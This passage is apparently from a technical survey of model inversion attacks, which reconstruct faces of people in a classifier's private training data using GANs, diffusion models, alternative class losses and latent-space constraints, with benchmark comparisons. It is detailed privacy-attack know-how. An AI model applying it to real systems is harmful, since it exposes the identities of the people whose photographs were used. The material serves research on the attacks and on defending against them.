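|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | GAN whose discriminator also classifies | conditional GAN | ready-made StyleGAN2 |
| Needed from the target before the search | scores for the public images | scores and gradients | nothing |
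| New training for each target | yes | yes, unless the targets recognise the same people | no |
| Image size in the original face tests | 64 × 64 | 64 × 64 | 224 × 224 |

The main limit on using a ready-made generator is that someone must already have trained one on the right kind of image. Yuan and colleagues point out that there may be none for specialised tasks such as diagnosing disease. They trained their own generator on X-rays of healthy chests, and PLG-MI then reached 82% against a classifier of 14 diseases.

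Comparing accuracy figures across papers is risky because each group trains its own target classifiers. In *MIBench*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran the attacks under the same conditions, with FFHQ as the public data and a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub as the target. A lower FID is better.

| Attack | Accuracy at 64 × 64 | FID | Accuracy at 224 × 224 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | 15% | 92 | 7% | 120 |
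| KED-MI | 40% | 61 | 25% | 125 |
| PLG-MI | 99.8% | 74 | 93% | 118 |
| PPA | 84% | 31 | 91% | 46 |

At the lower resolution, PLG-MI's fitted generator gave the higher accuracy. At the higher resolution, the two leading attacks had nearly the same accuracy, but PPA's images were much closer to real photographs. Qiu and colleagues showed 160 people five private photographs of a person and asked them to pick the three most similar reconstructions from the high-resolution attacks. The participants chose 56% of PPA's images and 33% of PLG-MI's. So for high-resolution images of faces, training a generator for each target seems to help little, at least when a good StyleGAN2 is available.

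PPDG-MI, a 2024 attack covered in *Model Inversion Attacks*, starts with a generator trained on public images and fits it to the target in rounds. In each round, it searches the generator's latent space, selects some of the reconstructions, and tunes the generator on them as if they were private images.

### What the public images must supply

The public data does not have to be large. Zhang and colleagues cut the number of people in GMI's public data from 1,000 to 100, with the private data unchanged, and attack accuracy fell by at most 7 percentage points (from 78% to 72% for VGG16). But these figures appear to come from the test in which the attacker already has a photograph with the centre masked, since GMI reached only 28% on VGG16 without one. A small public set might reduce accuracy more when the generator has to produce the whole face.

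The style of the images mattered more. Zhang and colleagues trained the generator on PubFig83, which has 13,600 photographs of 83 people and in which sunglasses are more common than in CelebA. Accuracy was 21 to 30 points lower than with the full CelebA public set. The small number of people cannot be the main reason, because training on 100 people from CelebA had given 72% accuracy on VGG16, compared with 48% for PubFig83. Rotating the faces until the eyes were level and cropping away the background raised accuracy to between 66% and 70%.

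How the images were prepared also seems to explain a disagreement between two later papers. In both, the attacked model was a VGG16 trained on CelebA at 64 by 64 pixels. The first three rows are from Yuan and colleagues, and the last is from *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024).

| Public images | GMI | KED-MI | PLG-MI |
|---|---|---|---|
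| Other people from CelebA | 21% | 63% | 97% |
| FFHQ | 11% | 34% | 89% |
| FaceScrub | 2% | 5% | 55% |
| FaceScrub, cleaned and aligned | 11% | 39% | 83% |

The two papers' results differ by at most three points for every attack on CelebA and FFHQ, but by up to 34 points on FaceScrub. Yuan and colleagues describe only cropping and resizing the FaceScrub photographs, whereas Li and colleagues used a cleaned and aligned version. Much of the apparent difference between two populations of faces may therefore be a difference in framing, which an attacker can correct.

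This also makes it hard to predict from overall image statistics which public data will work. *Plug & Play Attacks* reports an FID of 22 between FaceScrub and CelebA and 59 between FFHQ and CelebA, which suggests that FaceScrub should be the better substitute. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues it was much the worse one. (The images in the two papers had different crops and resolutions, so the comparison is rough.)

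A harder test uses a StyleGAN2 trained on MetFaces, a collection of 1,336 faces from works of art. PPA still reached success rates of 73% to 80% against the three FaceScrub classifiers at 224 by 224 pixels, but only 31% to 40% against the three CelebA classifiers. Some of these successes may be false positives, since the evaluation classifier is scoring paintings.

Fitting the generator to the target did not make up for such poor training images. Qiu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-152 trained on CelebA at 224 by 224 pixels, using first FFHQ and then MetFaces as the public data. PLG-MI fell from 95% to 13% and KED-MI from 17% to 0.2%, while PPA fell from 94% to 46%. The FID of PLG-MI's images was 394, so its generator probably never learned to generate convincing faces from so few examples. Switching to MetFaces changed both the number of images and their style, so the test does not show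 which did more damage.

### Missing traits and default traits

The search can return only images that the generator can produce. If no latent vector produces a trait, no loss function or search procedure can recover it, however clearly the classifier responds to it. For example, MetFaces contains few people with dark skin, so a generator trained on it may be unable to produce images of some of the people in a private dataset. The PPA paper attributes the attack's failures with MetFaces to this lack of variety.

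Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem with handwritten digits, training a target classifier on 0 to 4 and a generator on 5 to 9. When GMI searched for a 0, it tended to return a 6. The target classified the 6 as a 0 because it had no class for 6 and the two digits contain a similar loop. GMI's attack accuracy, measured with a classifier trained on all ten digits, was 8%.

KED-MI did draw recognisable zeros from the same public digits, with an overall accuracy of 68%. A generator can evidently produce shapes that lie between its training images, and fitting it to the target makes useful ones easier to find. GMI's much better result on digits in the original experiment may be partly due to the blended digits in its public data, which could have supplied some of the missing shapes, but the two experiments also differ in other ways.

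The opposite error is harder to notice. Suppose 95% of a generator's faces have light skin, and the target's score for a person does not depend on skin tone. About 95% of the reconstructions will then show light skin, whatever the person's skin tone. The trait comes from the public data, so the attacker learns nothing about the person from it. If the person does have light skin, the reconstruction will look more revealing than it is.

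The StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ generates whole heads with scenery behind them, but the photographs PPA's targets learned from are close crops with almost no background. The scenery in a reconstruction therefore comes entirely from the generator. A fair test of whether facial traits come from the target or the generator needs a control like the one Zhang and colleagues used for GMI, with faces generated without access to the target.

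Reconstructions could also be copies of public photographs. To check, Chen and colleagues found the public image closest to each target person and compared it with the reconstructions from GMI and KED-MI. Both attacks had produced new faces.

### Replacing the GAN with a diffusion model

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from images. In training, a network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives an image $x_0$ mixed with random noise $\epsilon$ and learns to predict the noise. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) used a conditional diffusion model for label-only inversion, and Li and colleagues used one for their white-box attack, Diff-MI.

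Diff-MI gives public images pseudo-labels the same way PLG-MI does, then trains a diffusion model to generate images for each label. The attacker then fine-tunes the model by generating images from noise, classifying them with the target, and updating the model's weights to reduce the class loss. Changing all the layers ruined the images, because the class loss conflicts with the model's original task of predicting noise. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted only the part that processes the label and five layers in the middle of the network.

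The search itself works differently from a GAN-based one. Diff-MI has no latent vector to adjust. It begins with an image of random noise and changes the pixels directly to minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y, t) \rVert^2 + L_{\text{cls}}(T(x_0), y), \qquad x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

where $t$ sets the amount of noise, which falls over the course of the search. Take a pixel with the value 0.5, noise of 1 and $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$. The mixture is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network predicts noise of 0.7, the pixel adds $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to the first term. The network predicts noise well when the image underneath looks like those it learned from, so the first term penalises unnatural images, and the second is a class loss.

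Like the early attacks, this method searches over pixels, but its penalty is much better than their hand-written smoothness rules. A GAN limits every candidate to images it can generate, whereas here an unusual trait only raises the first term. In principle, a strong enough class loss could therefore produce a trait that the public images lack, but it could also produce meaningless patterns. Diff-MI even ends with a round of projected gradient descent, a method better known for making the small pixel changes that fool classifiers.

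With FFHQ as the public data and targets trained on CelebA at 64 by 64 pixels, Diff-MI gave more realistic images than PLG-MI and slightly lower accuracy:

| Target | PLG-MI accuracy | FID | Diff-MI accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 87% | 44 | 78% | 29 |
| ResNet-152 | 97% | 44 | 95% | 38 |
| Face.evoLVe | 93% | 48 | 93% | 38 |

When the public data were images of other people from CelebA, accuracy was 2 to 5 points lower. Li and colleagues argue that once accuracy is this high, image quality matters more to a human observer. They acknowledge that training a model for each target requires more computation.

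Diff-MI's advantage over PPA is less certain. Li and colleagues report that PPA's accuracy was only 20% to 23% at 64 by 64 pixels, far behind Diff-MI. On a ResNet-152 at 224 by 224, they report 77% for PPA and 91% for Diff-MI. But Qiu and colleagues got 94% from PPA at the higher resolution with the same architecture and the same public and private collections. They also found that PPA's accuracy at the lower resolution rose from 43% to 84% when the search ran for 600 steps instead of 50. PPA's poor results against Diff-MI may therefore be partly due to its search settings.

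GANs remain the standard choice in benchmarks. The 2025 version of *MIBench* includes twelve attacks, none of which uses a diffusion model. Five use StyleGAN or StyleGAN2, three use a Wasserstein GAN like GMI's, two use conditional GANs, and KED-MI uses its own design. The twelfth is an add-on that uses the generator of the attack it is combined with.

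## The class loss: keeping a useful gradient

The class loss steers the search among the images the generator can produce. GMI and KED-MI both use $-\log p_c$, or *cross-entropy*, the usual loss for training classifiers. Its gradient shrinks as the classifier's confidence in the chosen class rises, so the image may stop changing while it still shows the wrong face.

### Why cross-entropy stalls

In terms of the logits, the loss is

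$$L = -\log p_c = -l_c + \log \sum_k e^{l_k}$$

When the chosen logit $l_c$ rises, the term $-l_c$ falls at a rate of 1, and the logarithm rises at a rate of $e^{l_c} / \sum_k e^{l_k}$, which is $p_c$ itself. The other logits appear only in the logarithm. So

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial l_c} = p_c - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial l_k} = p_k \quad \text{for } k \neq c$$

With logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the first class as the chosen one, the gradients are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, so a descent step raises the chosen logit and lowers the other two. Once $p_c$ reaches 0.99, the gradient on the chosen logit is −0.01, and the gradients on all the other logits add up to 0.01. The gradient for the latent vector is a weighted sum,

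$$\nabla_z L = \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial l_k} \nabla_z l_k$$

so it shrinks along with them. GMI's weight of 100 on the class loss only delays this. The weighted gradient on the chosen logit is −1 at a probability of 0.99, and −0.01 at 0.9999.

A classifier can assign a probability of 0.99 to a face that is still wrong. If the search starts from a bearded face and a few changes around the eyes raise the probability to 0.99, little gradient is left to remove the beard.

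*Plug & Play Attacks* tested this on ten people from FaceScrub. For each person, the search ran twice from the same starting image, once with cross-entropy and once with PPA's loss. Both losses led to high scores, but the cross-entropy gradients soon shrank. In the example shown, cross-entropy left the face close to the starting image, while PPA's loss changed it considerably.

### Losses that keep pushing

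PPA's loss is a distance from hyperbolic geometry, the *Poincaré distance*:

$$L = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u - v \rVert^2}{(1 - \lVert u \rVert^2)(1 - \lVert v \rVert^2)}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the list of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values. The target $v$ is 0.9999 for the chosen class and 0 for every other class, because an exact 1 would make the denominator zero. Distances grow very quickly for vectors whose length is close to 1, so the loss is still large when the classifier is already confident.

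A made-up classifier with three classes shows the difference. The gradients are those on the chosen logit, which is the first of the three.

| Logits | $p_c$ | Cross-entropy | Gradient | Poincaré loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 0 | 0.997 | 0.0028 | −0.0028 | 8.52 | −0.125 |
| 18, 2, 0 | 0.9999999 | 0.0000001 | −0.0000001 | 7.71 | −0.056 |

Between the two rows, the cross-entropy gradient almost disappears, while the Poincaré gradient only halves. The Poincaré loss also depends on more than the probabilities. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes the chosen logit a smaller share of the total, which raises the loss.

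In an attack on a ResNeSt-101 trained on FaceScrub, PPA's accuracy was 94% with the Poincaré loss but 76% with cross-entropy, even at the best of three learning rates.

PLG-MI uses a simpler formula, the *max-margin loss*:

$$L = -l_c + \max_{j \neq c} l_j$$

The max-margin loss has a gradient of −1 on the chosen logit, +1 on the highest of the others and 0 on the rest, whatever the probabilities are. Yuan and colleagues compared it with cross-entropy and the Poincaré loss in attacks on a VGG16 trained on CelebA. In the searches they tracked for 100 people, the cross-entropy gradient soon dropped to almost nothing, and the max-margin gradient shrank least. The chosen logit kept rising under the max-margin loss but levelled off under the other two. Max-margin also gave the highest attack accuracy, and its lead was larger when the public images differed more from the private ones.

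LOMMA, the 2023 attack by Nguyen and colleagues, leaves the other classes out of the loss. They argue that cross-entropy suits classification better than inversion. Suppose the chosen class has a logit of 5 and the only other class has a logit of 4. Either raising the chosen logit to 6 or lowering the other to 3 brings the chosen class's probability to 0.88, so cross-entropy gives both changes the same loss, even though lowering the other logit only makes the image less like the other class.

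They therefore maximise the chosen logit directly. Let $f$ be the features that the target classifier computes just before its final scores, and $w_c$ the last layer's weights for the chosen class, so that $l_c = f \cdot w_c$. The loss is

$$L = -f \cdot w_c + \lambda \lVert f - f_{\text{reg}} \rVert^2$$

where $f_{\text{reg}}$ is a reference feature vector estimated from public images. Without the second term, the search could lower the loss just by making all the features larger, since doubling $f$ doubles every logit. With it, the loss is lowest at

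$$f = f_{\text{reg}} + \frac{w_c}{2\lambda}$$

which is the reference plus a fixed step in the direction of the class's weights. The full loss is therefore equivalent to a squared distance from one point in feature space. The gradient of the logit part is always −1, and the regulariser pulls back harder as the features move away from the reference.

Nguyen and colleagues used a separate face recogniser to compare the features of reconstructed faces with those of private photographs for three people picked at random. When KED-MI used cross-entropy, the features were far apart for two of the people. With the logit loss, the features were close for all three.

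A fourth option keeps cross-entropy but changes its target. Training with ordinary *label smoothing* asks the classifier for slightly less than full confidence, for instance 0.95 for the right class, with the rest spread over all the classes. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, reverse the sign and use the result in the search:

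$$L = -\sum_j q_j \log p_j, \qquad q_c = 1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{C}, \qquad q_k = \frac{\alpha}{C} \quad \text{for } k \neq c$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\alpha = -0.05$. FaceScrub has 530 classes, which makes the target 1.0499 for the chosen class and −0.00009 for each of the others. These still add up to 1, so the gradient on each logit is $p_j - q_j$, by the same derivation as before. Since no probability can reach 1.0499, the gradient on the chosen logit never falls to zero. It is about −0.06 at a probability of 0.99, and −0.05 at a probability of 1.

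| $p_c$ | Cross-entropy | Negatively smoothed | Max-margin | Logit, without regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.55 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.06 | −1 | −1 |
| 1.00 | 0 | −0.05 | −1 | −1 |

The table leaves out the Poincaré loss because its gradient depends on the logits themselves and not only on the probability.

### Step size and direction

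How much a small gradient slows the search depends on the optimiser. GMI uses gradient descent with momentum, so a gradient that stays ten times smaller makes the steps about ten times smaller. KED-MI, PLG-MI and PPA use Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a shrinking gradient shortens the steps much less, at least until the gradient is too small to compute accurately. The fading gradient therefore probably doesn't fully explain PPA's 18-point gain, and the gradient's direction may also matter.

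The direction that cross-entropy gives is easier to see after taking out the factor that shrinks:

$$-\nabla_z L = (1 - p_c)\left(\nabla_z l_c - \sum_{k \neq c} \frac{p_k}{1 - p_c} \nabla_z l_k\right)$$

The fractions add up to 1, so the search raises the chosen logit and lowers a weighted average of the others. The max-margin loss does the same but puts all the weight on the largest of the other logits. If one other class holds most of the remaining probability, the gradients of the two losses point in nearly the same direction and differ mainly in size. The logit loss gives a different direction because it does not depend on the other logits.

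An attacker can also compensate for a small gradient by taking larger steps. Smith and colleagues kept PPA's generator and target classifiers but changed the loss and raised the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.05. With the negatively smoothed loss, attack accuracy against an ordinary ResNet-152 rose from 82% to 97% when the classifier was trained on FaceScrub, and from 46% to 70% when it was trained on CelebA. They also report large gains against several defended classifiers. Because the loss and the learning rate changed together, it is unclear from these results how much the new loss contributed.

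Plain cross-entropy at the higher learning rate was sometimes even better. It gave the best result against a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub with MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Accuracy rose from 49% with standard PPA to 91%.

That result is surprising, because *Plug & Play Attacks* reports that searches using cross-entropy with learning rates of 0.05 and 0.1 often overshot and ended on unrealistic images. Smith and colleagues lowered the rate after 20, 30 and 40 of the 50 steps, which may have helped the search settle after large early steps. The target classifiers also differed, so the schedule is only one possible explanation.

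### Fitting the quirks of one classifier

A gradient that never fades can let the search keep raising the score by exploiting accidents of one classifier's weights, without making the face more like the person. Nguyen and colleagues call this *MI overfitting*, by analogy with a classifier that learns the noise in its training data. In inversion, the search adjusts the image to fit the noise in the classifier.

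They measured how common this is by running KED-MI with ordinary cross-entropy against a ResNet-152 and passing 1,500 reconstructions to a VGG16 trained on the same people. For 26.7% of them, the class loss was low on the ResNet-152 but high on the VGG16. The search had not used the VGG16, so these images probably fit something specific to the ResNet-152. Overfitting therefore happens even with a loss whose gradient fades.

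An attacker would not normally have a second classifier of the same people, and cannot train one without the private photographs. LOMMA makes substitutes by *distillation*, which means training one network to imitate another's outputs:

1. The attacker chooses several student networks with different architectures from the target. For the face recognisers, Nguyen and colleagues used three sizes of EfficientNet.
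2. The attacker runs the public images through the target and trains each student to give the same outputs. No private images or true labels are necessary.
3. During the search, the attacker passes each candidate image to the target and to all the students, and averages the class losses.

With $N$ students $S_1, \dots, S_N$ and the target $T$, the loss for an image $x$ is

$$L_{\text{avg}}(x) = \frac{1}{N+1}\left(L(x; T) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x; S_i)\right)$$

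Suppose one image has a class loss of 0.01 on the target and 4 on each of three students, and another has 0.5 on the target and 0.8 on each student. The first image has the lower loss on the target, but LOMMA averages the loss over all four models, which gives 3.0 for the first image and 0.73 for the second, so the second ranks higher. A quirk of the target is unlikely to recur in all three students, whereas a feature that the target uses consistently, such as the shape of a nose, should carry over.

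Like KED-MI's discriminator, the students learn about the private people only from the target's scores for public images. They may also copy any mistakes the target makes on those images, so they are a weaker check than a classifier trained on the private photographs.

Nguyen and colleagues added the logit loss and the student models to existing attacks, separately and together, without changing each attack's generator. All the target classifiers in this table recognise people from CelebA.

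| Target and public images | Attack | Cross-entropy | Logit loss | Students | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, CelebA | GMI | 31% | 79% | 61% | 82% |
| ResNet-152, CelebA | KED-MI | 81% | 92% | 85% | 93% |
| VGG16, CelebA | GMI | 19% | 70% | 52% | 78% |
| VGG16, CelebA | KED-MI | 74% | 89% | 82% | 90% |
| ResNet-152, FFHQ | GMI | 17% | 56% | 51% | 72% |
| ResNet-152, FFHQ | KED-MI | 53% | 68% | 64% | 77% |

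The logit loss alone brought GMI to 79% on the ResNet-152, close to what KED-MI reached with cross-entropy. Much of the apparent weakness of GMI's generator therefore came from the class loss. GMI's larger gain may also reflect its optimiser, since plain momentum does not offset a fading gradient. However, GMI also had more room to improve.

With CelebA as the public data, adding students to KED-MI's logit loss made a difference of about one percentage point or less, which is within the spread of the results. With FFHQ, the students added nearly 10 points to KED-MI and 16 to GMI. This may be because the target's scores are less reliable when the generator's images differ in style from the private ones, which makes the students' scores more useful.

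The same additions raised the accuracy of the variational attack by Wang and colleagues from 60% to 75% on a ResNet-34 with a StyleGAN generator. When each was added alone, the logit loss again raised accuracy more than the students did.

### Which loss works best

Qiu and colleagues compared the losses within one attack, PPA, using FFHQ as the public data and a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub as the target. Their version of the logit loss appears to have no feature regulariser. They ran each loss on the target alone, then with three student models.

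| Class loss | Target alone | With three students |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.9% | 94.6% |
| Max-margin | 81.2% | 91.8% |
| Logit | 88.6% | 94.5% |
| Poincaré | 91.3% | 90.1% |

On the target alone, the Poincaré loss was best and cross-entropy worst, as in PPA's own test. Max-margin beat cross-entropy by only 4 points, which fits the algebra above, since two losses with similar gradient directions should behave similarly under Adam. The logit loss, whose gradient points in a different direction, did better than both.

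This ranking contradicts Yuan and colleagues, who found max-margin better than the Poincaré loss. They had already trained their generator with the max-margin loss, which might favour the same loss in the search. But PPA's learning rate and number of steps came from work with the Poincaré loss. The best loss evidently depends on the rest of the attack.

Qiu and colleagues recommend the logit loss when the attacker uses students. Adding students raised its attack accuracy from 88.6% to 94.5%, but cross-entropy, which had been worst on the target alone, rose by 18 points and finished level with it. The students may have restored the missing gradient. If the target gives an image a probability of 0.99 and each of three students gives it 0.6, the cross-entropy gradient on the chosen logit is −0.01 in the target and −0.4 in each student. The search therefore keeps moving towards images to which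 the students also give a high probability. The Poincaré loss already had a usable gradient, and adding students did not improve its accuracy.

So when the target is confident, the cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes and the score no longer shows whether the face is right. Max-margin, logit and Poincaré losses address the vanishing gradient but still rely on the same score. The Poincaré and max-margin losses come from research on *adversarial examples*, images with small changes designed to fool a classifier. Pushing the score up strongly is useful there because the image does not have to look like the class it is assigned to.

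A persistent gradient can move the search away from a poor start, as in PPA's test on ten people, but it can also move it past a good face. *Plug & Play Attacks* shows an image made with the Poincaré loss at a learning rate of 0.1, twenty times the usual one. The target classifier scored it near 1.0 although it did not share the person's features. Cross-entropy roughly limits this problem because the search slows down once the classifier is confident. A plain logit or max-margin loss has no such limit, so the attacker has to restrain the search through the number and size of its steps, a regulariser, student models or random changes to the image.

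It is hard to tell from accuracy alone whether a stronger push has gone too far. Of the eight combinations that Qiu and colleagues compared, the logit loss with students produced the images closest to the private photographs in the feature space of FaceNet, a face recogniser trained on other data, but the furthest from them in the feature space of the evaluation classifier.

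## The realism term: what the discriminator adds and what it costs

GMI uses both the generator and a realism term to restrain a search that keeps raising the class score, but most later attacks leave out the realism term. Of the eight attacks whose settings Qiu and colleagues list in *MIBench*, only GMI and KED-MI use it.

### Why a discriminator might help

A generator produces faces reliably only for latent vectors like those it received in training. A vector of 100 random numbers from a standard bell curve almost always has a length between 8 and 12. A gradient search can reach a vector of length 30 if that raises the class score, but the generator was not trained to produce realistic images from such vectors.

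*MIRROR* (An, Tao and colleagues, 2022) followed, step by step, searches of StyleGAN's latent space for one person a ResNet-50 was trained to recognize. The searches started from the six random faces that the classifier scored highest for that person. With no limit on the latent vector, they moved far from typical vectors and the faces became scrambled, in one run by step 4,900.

The discriminator term is meant to steer the search back towards more natural images. A scrambled face should get a low score, and the gradient of that score should point towards more natural images. Yeh and colleagues used a prior loss for the same purpose in inpainting. But a discriminator trains only on real images and the generator's typical outputs. A scrambled face from an extreme latent vector resembles neither, so its score may not be low.

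### Why later attacks dropped it

*Plug & Play Attacks* leaves out the discriminator because it rewards likeness to the public images, which is a drawback when the private images look different. Suppose the discriminator was trained on paintings, but the private images are photographs. It scores a painted-looking face 3 and a photographic one 1, and the target classifier gives the painted face a class probability of 0.90. With GMI's weight of 100 on the class loss, the photographic face has the lower total loss only if its class probability is above about 0.918. The realism term has a small effect at this weight, but it favours the wrong image, and a larger realism term would increase the effect.

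The generator still tends to produce images like the public ones, but it can often produce unusual ones too. Without the discriminator, the search has no penalty for unusual images.

An and colleagues argue, as a separate objection, that a discriminator is a poor judge of naturalness in general, even when the public and private images look alike. They used the discriminator of a StyleGAN trained on CelebA to score real photographs and the reconstructions from several attacks. It gave some blurry reconstructions higher realism scores than CelebA photographs, which had been its examples of real images in training.

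They attribute this to how good the generator is by the end of training. The discriminator then has to separate generated images from real ones by small, low-level differences, and it no longer needs to check whether the whole image is a face. They also tried a discriminator from a half-trained GAN, which was no better. The blurry images came from other generators, so this test does not show how well a discriminator scores images from its own generator, which is what GMI uses it for.

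Few tests isolate the effect of the realism term. The most direct one is also by An and colleagues, who ran GMI with and without the discriminator against six face recognisers. They measured accuracy with a second classifier that recognises the same people, and image quality with the Natural Image Quality Evaluator (NIQE), which compares an image's statistics with those of natural photographs and gives better images lower scores.

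| Target classifier (private data) | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NIQE without | NIQE with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (VGGFace) | 40.4% | 35.0% | 6.82 | 6.72 |
| VGG16 with batch normalisation (VGGFace) | 44.9% | 45.3% | 6.78 | 6.65 |
| ResNet-50 (VGGFace2) | 33.5% | 30.0% | 6.94 | 6.89 |
| InceptionV1 (VGGFace2) | 17.8% | 17.1% | 6.57 | 6.56 |
| InceptionV1 (CASIA) | 9.8% | 8.6% | 6.76 | 6.73 |
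| SphereFace (CASIA) | 6.1% | 5.8% | 6.59 | 6.51 |

As expected, the discriminator made the images more natural in all six cases and lowered accuracy in five, but both effects were small. MIRROR's images had a NIQE of about 3.5, so the discriminator closed almost none of the gap between GMI and a better generator. Giving the term more weight changed little. The discriminator should do the most harm when the public and private collections differ as much as paintings and photographs do, but the test did not include such a case.

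### The latent spaces Z, W and W+

The attacks that dropped the discriminator mostly use StyleGAN, which offers several places to search. Its *mapping network* $f$ turns the latent vector $z$ into a second vector, $w$. Its *synthesis network* $g$ then builds the image in a series of blocks, from a 4 by 4 grid up to the full resolution. Each block receives a copy of $w$, which sets the mean and variance of the block's features. Early blocks mainly control pose and face shape, and later ones control fine detail and lighting.

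Z is the space of vectors $z$, and W is the space of vectors $w$. An attacker can also give each layer of the generator its own vector instead of a copy of the same $w$, and the space of all such combinations is W+. With the usual 512 numbers per vector and a generator of ten layers, W+ has 5,120 dimensions, nearly half as many as the pixel space of a 64 by 64 color image.

Every image that the generator can make from some $z$ it can also make from some $w$, and every image it can make from one $w$ it can make from a set of identical ones. For a class loss $L$ and $B$ blocks, the best achievable values are therefore in the order

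$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_B} L(g(w_1,\dots,w_B)) \;\le\; \min_{w} L(g(w,\dots,w)) \;\le\; \min_{z} L(g(f(z),\dots,f(z)))$$

The extra freedom of W+ can only improve the fit to the class. If the public images contain few people with both a certain face shape and a certain skin texture, the search can take the shape from one vector and the texture from another. But most of the added combinations never occurred in training, so the generator was not trained to turn them into natural images. The class loss does not rule out unnatural images either, as the failure of pixel search showed.

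W is also easier to search. An and colleagues explain that in Z, faces with a similar feature, such as the same nose, are scattered over many small regions, so a gradient search easily gets stuck. In W they lie closer together. When Qiu and colleagues ran MIRROR in both spaces, the evaluation classifier ranked the chosen person in its top five for 65% of the reconstructions from W and 46% of those from Z.

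### Clipping the latent vector

The simplest substitute for a discriminator is a fixed limit on each latent number, such as clipping every number in Z to between −1 and 1. Clipping kept the searches by An and colleagues among typical vectors, but three of the four final images they show were still unrecognisable. Some typical vectors evidently give broken images, and a long search can find them.

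Clipping in W is harder because its numbers do not follow a bell curve. The mapping network ends with a *leaky ReLU*, a function that keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by 0.2, which squeezes one side of the distribution. Just before this function, each number does follow a bell curve. MIRROR therefore undoes the last step, clips there, and redoes it:

$$p_i = \begin{cases} w_i & w_i \ge 0 \\ 5w_i & w_i < 0 \end{cases} \qquad p_i \leftarrow \max(\min(p_i,\, \mu_i + \sigma_i),\, \mu_i - \sigma_i) \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} p_i & p_i \ge 0 \\ 0.2\,p_i & p_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

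The attacker gets the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ by running many random latent vectors through the mapping network. If $\mu_i = 0.1$ and $\sigma_i = 0.8$, $p_i$ must stay between −0.7 and 0.9. Suppose a step of the search produces $w_i = -0.5$, which gives $p_i = -2.5$. Clipping raises $p_i$ to −0.7, and $w_i$ becomes −0.14. If the step produces $w_i = 0.6$ instead, clipping doesn't change it because it is within the limits.

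Clipping at this limit would alter many numbers even in an ordinary random face, because about a third of the values in a bell curve are more than one standard deviation from the mean. It also treats each number separately and ignores which combinations are common. An and colleagues compared it with a penalty that does take combinations into account, based on the distance from the average vector. Clipping reached 81.5% accuracy on a second classifier, compared with 56% for the penalty.

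MIRROR also inverted 100 classes of a ResNet-50 in each latent space, with and without clipping. Z+ gives each generator block its own $z$. The last column shows the share of people who preferred images from W with clipping, MIRROR's standard setting, to images from that row's setting.

| Space | Clipping | NIQE | Preferred W with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | no | 3.77 | 55% |
| Z | yes | 3.87 | 55% |
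| Z+ | no | 3.65 | 56% |
| Z+ | yes | 3.75 | 66% |
| W | no | 3.80 | 73% |
| W | yes | 3.46 | – |
| W+ | no | 3.99 | 86% |
| W+ | yes | 3.57 | 78% |

Without clipping, W+ gave the least natural images, as expected from the argument about freedom. Clipping helped in W and W+ but not in Z and Z+. People only slightly preferred images from clipped W to those from plain Z, so moving from Z to W makes images look slightly better only if the attacker also limits the search.

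MIRROR's overall results were much better than GMI's. When shown a MIRROR reconstruction next to photographs of five people, participants picked the right person 96% of the time, and 89% of the time when the other four were lookalikes.

### A penalty on the whole distribution

Wang and colleagues derive their realism term instead of choosing a rule. Their attack, VMI, looks for a distribution $q$ of images that is as close as possible to the distribution of images of the chosen person, $p(x \mid c)$. They measure closeness with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

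$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log q(x) - \log p(x)]$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Replacing $p(x \mid c)$ by Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{KL}(q(x) \,\|\, p(x \mid c)) = \mathbb{E}_{q}[-\log p(c \mid x)] + \text{KL}(q(x) \,\|\, p(x)) + \log p(c)$$

The first term is the average class loss. The second keeps the reconstructions close to private images in general, and the third does not depend on $q$.

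The attacker cannot compute the second term, because the distribution of private images is unknown. Wang and colleagues assume that the generator can produce images like the private ones, and they move the comparison to latent vectors. The divergence between two distributions of latent vectors is never smaller than the divergence between the images they produce, so lowering the first limits the second. They then use the generator's usual bell curve $p(z)$ in place of the unknown distribution for the private images. The objective becomes

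$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}[-\log C(G(z))] + \gamma\, \text{KL}(q(z) \,\|\, p(z))$$

where $\gamma$, which set the power of the class probability in the Bayesian reading of GMI, is now the weight of the penalty.

If $q$ is itself a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the penalty for each latent number is $\frac{1}{2}(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \log s^2)$. The penalty is zero when $m = 0$ and $s = 1$. Changing only the mean to 2 raises it to 2, and changing only the standard deviation to 0.1 raises it to 1.8. The penalty discourages both unusual latent vectors and near-identical reconstructions. A discriminator that scores one image at a time cannot discourage near-identical reconstructions. KED-MI also searches for a distribution, but it has no term that rewards spread. Wang and colleagues point out that, in theory, its distribution therefore shrinks to a single point.

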